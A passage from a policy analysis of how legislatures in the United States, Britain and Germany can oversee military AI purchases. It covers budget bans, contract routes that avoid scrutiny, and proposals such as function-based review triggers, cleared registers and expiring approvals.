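| Could outsiders see a breach? | Yes, the site was large and fixed | Yes, a hit leaves debris that other countries can track | No |
| Could the work move? | Research could, the site could not | The banned tests could not, but other weapons could do a similar job | Yes, to an intelligence agency |
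| Did its users want it? | Not much by 1975 | Yes at first, less as costs rose | Intelligence agencies wanted parts of it |
| What happened under the ban? | The army closed the site | No tests against objects in space | Two main parts reportedly continued |

Three well-known cases are too few to show which of these features mattered most, and bans that worked without incident tend to leave few records. The anti-satellite case gives some reason to think visibility mattered most. The Reagan administration wanted more tests, but the Soviet Union and amateur astronomers would have noticed one, and Congress would have heard about it within days.

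The size of the programs probably mattered too. Safeguard cost between $5 billion and $6 billion and needed thousands of people at a remote site. DARPA expected to spend about $54 million on the core of Total Information Awareness from 2003 to 2005, an amount that an intelligence agency could easily fit into its own budget.

AI software has most of the features that made the data-mining programme hard to stop. A drone looks the same from outside whether or not its software waits for a person to approve the target. The Pentagon can copy a model to another office in minutes or give it a new name, and an intelligence agency may already have a licence for the same product. The Pentagon's leaders also want more AI. Outsiders can see the big data centres that the largest models need, but they cannot tell from the building what a model is doing.

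A ban on a named programme is therefore likely to be weak. Members could instead forbid an activity, whichever office carries it out. The House draft already does this for surveillance, by barring the NSA from using a law on foreign intelligence to target Americans. Officials cannot avoid such a ban by renaming a project, but someone with access still has to check that they obey it. Members could also make funding depend on something an inspector can check. If the Pentagon may not pay for a drone until the test office has certified that its stop function works, auditors can look for the certificate without understanding the software.

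Secrecy would remain a problem, because Congress could publicly ban some use of AI while funding an exception in a classified annex that few people are allowed to read. The House draft gives legal force to spending tables in such an annex, as defence appropriations often do.

### Money outside the yearly budget

A ban that covers only the yearly appropriation now leaves out a lot of money. In July 2025 Republicans gave defence about $150 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The sum included $145 million for AI in attack drones and naval systems. Ken Calvert, who chairs the House defence appropriations subcommittee, told members that month that the yearly bill would provide another $831.5 billion, according to the Congressional Record (2025).

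Congress attached few conditions to the reconciliation money. Senate rules allow a simple majority to pass such a bill only if its clauses genuinely affect the budget, which makes it hard to add limits on how a weapon may work. In June 2025 the Senate's adviser on procedure ruled against a clause that would have cut the Pentagon's funding if it submitted its spending plans late. Democrats were already complaining that the administration had not explained how it would spend hundreds of billions of dollars (Army Times, *House appropriators OK rebukes to recent DOD scandals in budget bill*, 2025).

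To recover some oversight, the House draft for 2027 would require the Pentagon to break down the 2025 money by programme every year and report the balances every quarter until the money is spent. But the draft's ban on nuclear-armed interceptors would not apply to that money, because the ban covers only funds in the 2027 act. Nobody appears to be planning such interceptors, but a ban on some use of AI with the same wording would leave the Pentagon free to pay for that use with what remained from 2025.

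Much of the money may remain unspent. In November 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee complained in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the Pentagon had committed only half of the money almost a year after Congress granted it. That would have left roughly $75 billion uncommitted in the summer of 2026. Congress can still restrict any unspent money if it writes the ban to cover funds from earlier acts.

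The administration wanted to use reconciliation again, to pay for a large part of the 2027 defence request with a separate $350 billion package, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. *‘A terrible risk’* (Novelly, 2026) reports that Senate appropriators doubted in June that the package would pass. Their bill moves nearly $69 billion of the requested one-time money into the yearly budget, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. The committee says it wants steadier funding because companies will not build a factory on the strength of a single payment. The change would also bring that money under the yearly act's bans and reporting rules.

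### Refusing to spend, and spending elsewhere

Congress faces the opposite problem when a president will not spend the money it has approved. Under a 1974 law, the president can ask Congress to cancel funds and can withhold them for 45 days while Congress decides. If Congress does not agree, the president must release them. In August 2025 the Trump administration made such a request for $4.9 billion of foreign aid so late that much of the money would expire before the 45 days were over. The Supreme Court allowed the administration to keep withholding about $4 billion while a lawsuit over the money continued.

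The method used in that dispute, which was not about defence, could also weaken oversight of military AI. If Congress doubled the budget of the Pentagon's test office, the president could hold back the increase until it expired. A ban is harder to defeat this way because it only requires officials not to spend.

The administration has also spent money on purposes other than those Congress chose. During the government shutdown of October 2025, it identified about $8 billion in unspent research funds and drew on them to pay soldiers. Several budget lawyers thought this was illegal, because Congress had granted the money for research. Few members wanted to object to paying soldiers, and nobody had an obvious way to challenge the spending in court. Diverting money to a contested AI system might be harder to defend, because it would be less popular than paying soldiers, but a lawsuit would face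 much the same legal obstacles.

Members have responded partly by using bans to stop the Pentagon from ending programmes. The House draft forbids it to "pause, cancel, or terminate" the navy's next fighter, the Black Hawk helicopter, the E-7 radar aircraft and a set of missile-warning satellites. *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27* (Insinna, 2026) reports that Pentagon leaders had already signalled that they would continue the E-7. On this evidence, appropriators care at least as much about stopping the Pentagon from cancelling weapons as about stopping it from buying them.

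### AI in the 2027 defence appropriations

The general provisions of the House draft, which contain most of its spending bans, do not limit autonomous weapons or the military use of AI. They regulate where the Pentagon buys anchor chains, ball bearings and supercomputers, so appropriators are willing to write detailed rules. Members who want rules on the use of AI have mostly pursued them in the NDAA. The House version would extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, as described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

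The draft does withhold some AI money until the Pentagon submits plans to Congress. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and buys drones and other autonomous systems, would receive $1 billion, according to MeriTalk. It could not spend the money until 15 days after the Pentagon had sent the defence committees a "detailed execution plan". A further $5.25 billion for computing equipment would become available 30 days after the Pentagon submitted a similar plan. The clauses do not require either plan to cover test results, error rates or how a weapon chooses its targets. Appropriators could add those requirements in one sentence, and the Pentagon would then have to supply the information to get the money.

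Another clause would require the Pentagon's software to have a connecting layer that the government owns, separate from the supplier's code. This should make it easier to replace one company's model with another's, which would reduce both the Pentagon's dependence on a supplier such as Anthropic and the supplier's ability to insist on limits of its own. The draft also cuts $1 billion from the total to reflect expected savings from AI and more modern business processes.

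The full House Appropriations Committee approved its bill on 24 June by 34 votes to 27 (*Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), was still a draft on 15 November, more than six weeks after the budget year had begun. The Republican summary of the Senate bill lists $3 billion in additional yearly funds for the autonomous warfare group and mentions no limit on what the group may build.

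### What the Democratic majorities could do

Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. If the current Congress has not finished the 2027 appropriations by then, the Democrats will write the final version. They could add a ban on a particular use of AI, extend it to the money from 2025, and ask for test data in the execution plans. The president cannot veto individual clauses, so Trump would have to accept the ban or veto the whole defence budget.

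Democrats would still need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate on an appropriations bill, probably including some from Republicans. They would also risk being blamed if a dispute over AI delayed soldiers' pay. A narrow ban that some Republicans already favour, such as one on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, would be much easier to pass than a general limit on targeting software.

Democratic committee chairs will gain influence sooner. They will lead all four committees that the Pentagon customarily consults when it wants to move money into a new AI programme. They can refuse a request or ask for test results first, without a vote in either house or the president's signature. Trump's Pentagon overrode such a refusal in 2019 and could do so again, but it would then have to ask the same chairs for next year's budget.

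A Democratic Congress has forced a spending ban on a Republican president before. In June 1973 Congress passed a bill that immediately cut off money for bombing Cambodia and also contained funds the government needed. Nixon vetoed it, and the House failed to override him. Members then attached the ban to other spending bills, and with the budget year about to end, Nixon accepted a cut-off that would take effect on 15 August. American bombing continued until that day and then stopped.

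## Does AI pass through controls built for hardware?

Most of the controls described so far depend on a recognisable event, such as the ministry signing a contract above a certain price, asking for money for a new programme, or submitting a weapon for review. Buying a frigate usually involves at least two of these. AI software can reach the units that use it without any of them, even when officials follow every rule.

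Goussac and Boulanin trace the problem to the way armed forces buy hardware. The United States conceived the F-35 in the mid-1990s and received the first aircraft in 2011. In such programmes, officials settle the requirements early and move through fixed stages, each of which gives someone a chance to object. Engineers knew by the 1980s that this sequence suits software badly, and the computer scientist Barry Boehm proposed developing software in repeated rounds. Britain's defence ministry made that approach its default in 2024. It now aims to field a basic version quickly, improve it with experience, and finish digital programmes within three years. This makes sense for software, but legislators who examine a system at the start may see the least capable version the army ever uses.

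### Six ways past the legislature

Capable AI can be sold at prices too low for any price-based threshold to catch. Google offered its Gemini models for 47 cents per agency, undercutting the $1 offers that OpenAI and Anthropic made in August 2025. Even a large contract can begin with a small commitment. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon that year was worth up to $200 million, but the Pentagon committed only about $2 million at signing. A threshold would have caught the agreement only if it applied to the maximum value rather than the initial commitment.

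Orders under a framework contract can also escape notice. On 31 July 2025, the U.S. Army merged 75 contracts for Palantir's software, 15 of them prime contracts, into one ten-year agreement worth up to $10 billion (U.S. Army, 2025). Each army programme orders what it can pay for from a catalogue with unit prices, according to Defense-Aerospace's *U.S. Army Consolidates Software Buying Under $10B Deal With Palantir* (2025). An official quoted in Breaking Defense's *Army consolidates dozens of Palantir software contracts into one deal* (2025) called this buying "a la carte". The army does not have to spend the full $10 billion.

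Congress still grants the money for each programme, but the orders come out of many budget lines, and an order for a new analysis tool may look the same as an order for more user accounts. The arrangement also helps oversight, since staff can study one contract and one price list instead of 75. In the U.S. Army's *Smarter Acquisition*, officials estimate that the first contracts of this kind could save up to $5.3 billion, partly by cutting out middlemen. More are likely to follow, because the army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, called the Palantir deal "one of many" in Nextgov's *The Army’s giant data deal with Palantir is a harbinger* (2025).

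Software can also be part of a larger programme. The Bundestag's *2. Änderungs-/Ergänzungsmitteilung* (2026), a supplement to the budget committee's agenda for 8 July, lists development work on the Next Generation Weapon System, a planned combination of fighter aircraft, drones and a shared data network. AI will probably do much of the coordination, but the item's title does not mention it. Members would have to consult the classified papers to learn which decisions the software would make on its own.

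The same agenda includes a counterexample, HERKULES, the programme that has supplied the German armed forces with computers, networks and office software since 2006. When the ministry wanted to extend this old IT contract, it submitted to the committee the fourteenth amendment to the follow-up project and three orders under a framework contract with no end date. The supplement lists 16 large contract submissions, the same number the committee approved that day, so the HERKULES submission was probably approved. Seven of the 16 involved orders under existing agreements, which suggests that German framework contracts often return to the committee when a single order is large enough.

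Members could also check how the IT money was being spent, because the agenda included a ministry report on overpayments in 2024 and 2025 to BWI, the state-owned company that runs the armed forces' IT. But HERKULES came before the committee because of its price. The agenda does not show whether any of the work involved AI, and BWI could probably add a language model to its services for much less than €25 million.

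In the United States, the Pentagon can bypass much of ordinary procurement law by using an "other transaction". Congress allows these agreements for research and prototypes, mainly to attract companies that will not accept the government's usual accounting and contract rules. If the Pentagon chose the company competitively and the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can move to full production with that company without holding a new competition. According to Goussac and Boulanin, the Pentagon used a similar route for Replicator, a 2023 plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years.

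OpenAI and Anthropic received their 2025 awards as other transactions. At the time, the law required the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in advance only if a prototype agreement was worth more than $500 million. The awards to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI could together reach $800 million, but each had its own ceiling of $200 million.

Congress still noticed the awards, because the Pentagon announced them on 14 July 2025, just before the House Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2026 NDAA. Mintz's *AI Implications In Senate And House Committees' Versions Of FY 2026 NDAA* (2025) reports that the committee adopted a request by Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, for a briefing on the awards' scope and aims. The Pentagon had until 1 January 2026 to give the briefing, and by then the companies could have been working for almost six months.

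An update can add a function to software the government already has. In May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a $480 million contract for the targeting software Maven. That November, Palantir and Anthropic announced that American defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's software, on systems approved for secret data. The announcement did not mention a new Pentagon contract. Members of Congress who had examined Palantir's products in the spring would have had to look again at the end of the year to learn that the products now offered a general-purpose model.

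A general-purpose model can move from office work to military operations with no change to its software. In describing its Pentagon award, OpenAI stressed health care for service members and their families, purchasing data and defence against cyberattacks. The head of the Pentagon's AI office, Doug Matty, said that the four awards would serve "our warfighting domain as well as intelligence, business, and enterprise information systems", according to Mintz. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a model that summarises suppliers' reports can also summarise intelligence reports. Less than a year later, the Pentagon said in court that xAI's Grok had contributed to strikes on Iran, although the forces may have used it under a different agreement.

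### Britain's second Palantir agreement

The British ministry's dealings with Palantir show how a first purchase can make the next one hard to refuse. In 2022 the ministry signed a three-year agreement for about £75 million without advertising it. In *Land and Expand*, the legal commentator who writes as emptycity infers that the ministry relied on an exception for products that only one company can supply. That exception applies only if there is no reasonable alternative and the buyer has not tailored its requirements to exclude other companies.

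The second agreement is worth £240.6 million, more than three times as much as the first, according to Find Tender's *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2026), a notice on the government's procurement website. The software will support "live operational decision making" from April 2026 to March 2029. Again the ministry held no competition. In Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Defence* (2026), the minister, Luke Pollard, explains that the agreement covers existing services and that the ministry needed to keep critical capabilities running. This concern is reasonable if commanders already use the software every day, but it will apply equally when the agreement ends in 2029.

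The ministry published its plans before signing. According to an earlier Find a Tender notice, it made its decision on 17 December 2025 and then had to wait eight working days, until 30 December, in case another company objected. It signed on the last day. The House of Commons was on its Christmas break for nearly all of that time and did not debate the contract until 10 February.

Much of the criticism was about how Palantir had won the contract. Westminster Brief's *Ministry of Defence* records a former procurement minister asking whether the company had gained privileged access through Global Counsel, a firm that the Labour politician Peter Mandelson then controlled. UK Defence Journal's *Baroness warns of unpleasant smell over Palantir contract* reports Baroness Goldie telling the House of Lords that British companies had wanted to bid. The government replied that it had chosen Palantir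 for its capabilities and record. These were proper questions, but members would not learn from the answers what the software recommends to a commander or how often it is wrong. Anyone could ask for a redacted copy of the contract, but not until 90 days after the award.

### An invented example

Suppose an army pays €9 million for a one-year licence to use target-analysis software, then renews it three times, bringing the total to €36 million over four years. This example is invented, but each step resembles something in the contracts above.

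At first the software marks vehicles in satellite images, and an analyst identifies them. An update in the second year makes it more accurate at night. Another update, halfway through the third year, lets it rank the vehicles as targets and suggest which to strike first. The table shows what would alert a legislator in each country if the ministry treated every renewal as a separate contract.

| Event | Germany | United States | Britain |
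|---|---|---|---|
| First licence, €9 million | No vote | Possibly an entry in the Pentagon's daily contract announcements | Public notice, unless the ministry claims a security exemption |
| First update, better at night | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Second renewal, total €27 million | No vote | Possibly another entry | Possibly another notice |
| Second update, ranks targets | Nothing | Nothing, unless officials decide that Directive 3000.09 applies | Probably nothing |
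| Third renewal, total €36 million | No vote | Possibly another entry | Possibly another notice |

The German ministry would need approval for a single four-year contract worth €36 million. Even then, members would vote at a time when the software only marked vehicles, and they would have to ask about future updates without knowing what they might be. If the ministry instead split the purchase into yearly licences to avoid a vote, members could fairly accuse it of evading the law, but a yearly licence is also a normal way to sell software.

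American members would have granted the money as part of a much larger budget line. They might hear about the second update if it needed a waiver under Directive 3000.09. In Britain, any member who had heard of the software could ask the minister about it. British procurement law specifically allows changes to defence contracts that take advantage of new technology, so the ministry might not have to treat the second update as a new purchase.

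In all three countries, payments trigger the formal alerts. The software begins to recommend whom to attack between two payments, so the change that matters most to people on the ground doesn't trigger an alert.

### What SIPRI and the House of Representatives propose

Goussac and Boulanin want governments to deal with these problems while buying the software. Officials should first ask whether they need AI or whether another method would work. They should be able to test the supplier's claims themselves or through an outside evaluator they trust. They should also settle who is responsible for each decision, because responsibility can become unclear when a product changes every few months.

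The report therefore recommends that the ministry write into its documents requirements that the buyer can test before it invites offers, because they are hard to add later. It also recommends that governments publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates, the records a supplier must keep and the tests a product must pass. Finally, it recommends that states compare their practices in international talks on military AI.

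Published standards would help members of parliament a great deal, although none of the three recommendations is about parliaments. A rapporteur who knows that the ministry accepts one wrong identification in 50 can ask whether the software meets that limit, and whether the limit still makes sense once the software ranks targets. But a ministry in a hurry could set lax standards or none. Ukraine reportedly reviews products on its Brave1 marketplace for legal and ethical problems, but has released few details about how it does so.

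The House's version of the 2027 NDAA goes further on speed. A House Armed Services subcommittee set out the clauses in May 2026 in *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. Congress normally gives the Pentagon separate money for research, for buying equipment and for running it. Software doesn't fit these categories well, because the same team may fix a bug and add a feature in the same week. Section 1511 would let the Pentagon use any of the three kinds of money at any stage of a software product's life, from the first prototype to upgrades and retirement. An official commission on Pentagon budgeting recommended this in March 2024.

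Programme managers would no longer have to stop work because they had the wrong kind of money. But Congress would lose a useful signal, because the Pentagon now has to request procurement money when a project moves from research to purchase, and members can then ask what has changed. In the invented example, the army could pay for the second update from its budget for running costs. The clause would require progress reports every 90 days, but these would cover only the new financial rules and would end once the Pentagon issued them.

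Section 1512 sets a goal of putting new AI models on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release, which would turn an instruction in Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January memo into a legal objective. The Pentagon would have to test the models' security, including by attacking them, and keep a registry of their versions, performance and compliance. It would report to Congress each year until 2030 on progress towards the 30-day goal. The clause does not require those reports to include error rates, and does not give members of Congress access to the registry.

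Section 1513, which orders an update to Directive 3000.09, is the most useful clause for oversight. It would probably cover the invented example after its second update. The Pentagon would need rules for fielding a system after a "material change" to its software, model, data or setting, and a timetable for reviewing systems again. Until the end of 2032, it would report to the defence committees twice a year on which systems and uses it had approved, restricted or suspended. But the Pentagon would decide which changes count as material, and the clause calls for procedures to field changed systems "rapidly".

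### Triggers based on function

A legislature could base its right to review a purchase on what the software does. The ministry would have to submit a purchase to the committee whenever the software ranks or selects targets, steers a weapon in an attack, or searches data about the country's own residents, however little the licence cost.

Export-control lists already cover some technology, such as night-vision devices, because of its technical features, whatever it costs. The 2026 NDAA has two similar rules for AI, according to GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* (2026). One bans products such as DeepSeek's and limits waivers to purposes such as research. The other requires testing standards for publicly available models that the intelligence agencies run in classified systems. The second rule is especially useful for general-purpose models, because moving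 a model from an office network to a secret one requires a security approval that officials can record.

If the committee had to vote on every purchase that included AI, it would either delay purchases or approve them unread. The Pentagon already had hundreds of AI projects in 2022, and before long nearly every vehicle and computer system will contain some AI. Legislators could instead vote only on AI that performs one of a short list of functions, and ask to be notified of the rest. The ministry would still classify each product, and it might describe target-ranking software as a planning aid. To discourage this, auditors could examine a sample of the purchases that the ministry had left off the list.

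### Fresh approval after a material change

Even a good rule on function applies only once if nobody reviews the software again. American medical regulation offers a way to handle frequent updates. Since 2022, a medical device maker has been able to ask the regulator to approve a plan of future changes along with the device. It can then make those changes without a new application, but has to apply again for any others.

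For the €40 million drones in the earlier example, the plan could allow any update that helps them fly through jamming, as long as they still recognise the same kinds of target and need a person's approval to attack. If the supplier wanted the drones to attack a new kind of target, or to continue without the operator when the radio link failed, the ministry would have to return to the committee.

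Officers would object that they cannot predict which change they will need next month, and that soldiers may die while a committee waits to meet. The law could let them install an urgent update at once and tell the committee within a few days. Permission would end after two months unless the committee agreed to extend it. This would work in Germany, but Congress cannot give a committee such a veto. It could instead bar the Pentagon from paying for further use of the update until the Pentagon's own testers had certified it.

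General-purpose models are harder to fit into such a plan. A new version may improve at hundreds of tasks and get worse at a few, and the supplier may not know which ones. If every new version needed a vote, the committee would have to meet almost constantly. It would be more practical to repeat the tests whenever the model changes and to hold a vote when the forces begin using it for something new.

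### A register for cleared legislators

Legislators cannot ask about a system they have never heard of, so the ministry could keep a register that gives each system's supplier, purpose, current version, users, test results and known failures. Legislators with security clearance, and a few of their staff, could read it in a secure room and see what had changed since their last visit.

The United States has a precedent for sharing information about its most secret military programmes. Since the late 1980s, the law has required the Pentagon to report on them to the defence committees every year and to give 30 days' notice before starting a new one. For the most sensitive programmes, the Pentagon can report to only a few senior members.

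Security officials could reasonably worry that a single register of every military AI system and its faults would be very valuable to a foreign spy. The ministry could store the details of each weakness separately and put only a short description in the register. If section 1512 became law, the Pentagon would have to compile much of this information anyway, although its registry would leave out software bought for a single weapon or mission.

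Keeping the register complete is probably the bigger problem. Auditors could compare it with the ministry's payments and ask about any missing software. This would uncover the €9 million licence, but not a free trial or a new feature in a product the army already had. Contracts that required suppliers to report new functions could help fill that gap.

### Rights to test and to stop

Before signing a contract, the ministry can insist on advance notice of updates, access to the software's logs, and permission for independent testers to try each version. It can also reserve the right to withhold payment, return to an earlier version, or end the contract if the software fails.

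Several governments have moved in this direction. Goussac and Boulanin report that in 2022 the Pentagon called for standard contract language on independent testing, monitoring, and what happens when it cannot use a product in line with its ethical principles. In November 2025 Britain's defence ministry launched a trial "AI Model Arena", where it can compare models on its own benchmarks for reliability and security. Germany's loitering-munition contracts already include a right to withdraw.

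Suppliers may refuse to share their code because they fear losing trade secrets, but many tests do not require it. Testers could give the target-analysis software 10,000 images of their own choosing, including ambulances and buses in snow, and count its mistakes. They would need time and staff, which the Pentagon's shrinking test office may not have.

The right may also not extend to the company that supplies the AI model. Field writes that both versions of the 2027 NDAA would by default give the government broader rights to use contractors' technical data, but that the Senate's version does not settle how those rights apply to subcontractors. If Palantir supplies the software and another company supplies the model inside it, the Pentagon might be able to test the whole product but learn little about what changed in the model. To prevent this, the main contract would have to require Palantir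 to obtain the same rights from its suppliers.

A right to stop is of little use if the forces cannot work without the product. The Pentagon allowed months for removing Anthropic's products, even though rival models were on sale. To make the right usable, legislators may have to fund a second supplier or require units to keep practising without the software. Both measures cost money, but they also protect the army if the supplier goes bankrupt or its service fails during a war.

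### Approvals that expire

Permission to use a system could lapse after a year or two unless the ministry submitted current test results. Some military authority already expires unless legislators renew it. Britain's Parliament has to pass a new Armed Forces Act every five years to keep the legal basis for military discipline, and Germany's Bundestag usually approves missions abroad for about a year at a time.

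Such a rule could become a formality. The Bundestag has hardly ever refused the government's requests to approve those missions, and a committee would be even less likely to switch off software that soldiers were using in combat, as the ministry would know. The law could make refusal easier by limiting its effect. Once permission lapsed, the army could have six months to correct the fault or find a replacement, during which it could keep using the software but not buy more licences or add functions.

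The ministry would have to give members an up-to-date account even for a routine renewal. Licences suit this arrangement because they already expire, so officials prepare the papers anyway. In the invented example, the ministry would have to list the year's updates each time it renewed the €9 million licence, and members would learn at the third renewal, about six months after the change, that the software had begun to rank targets.
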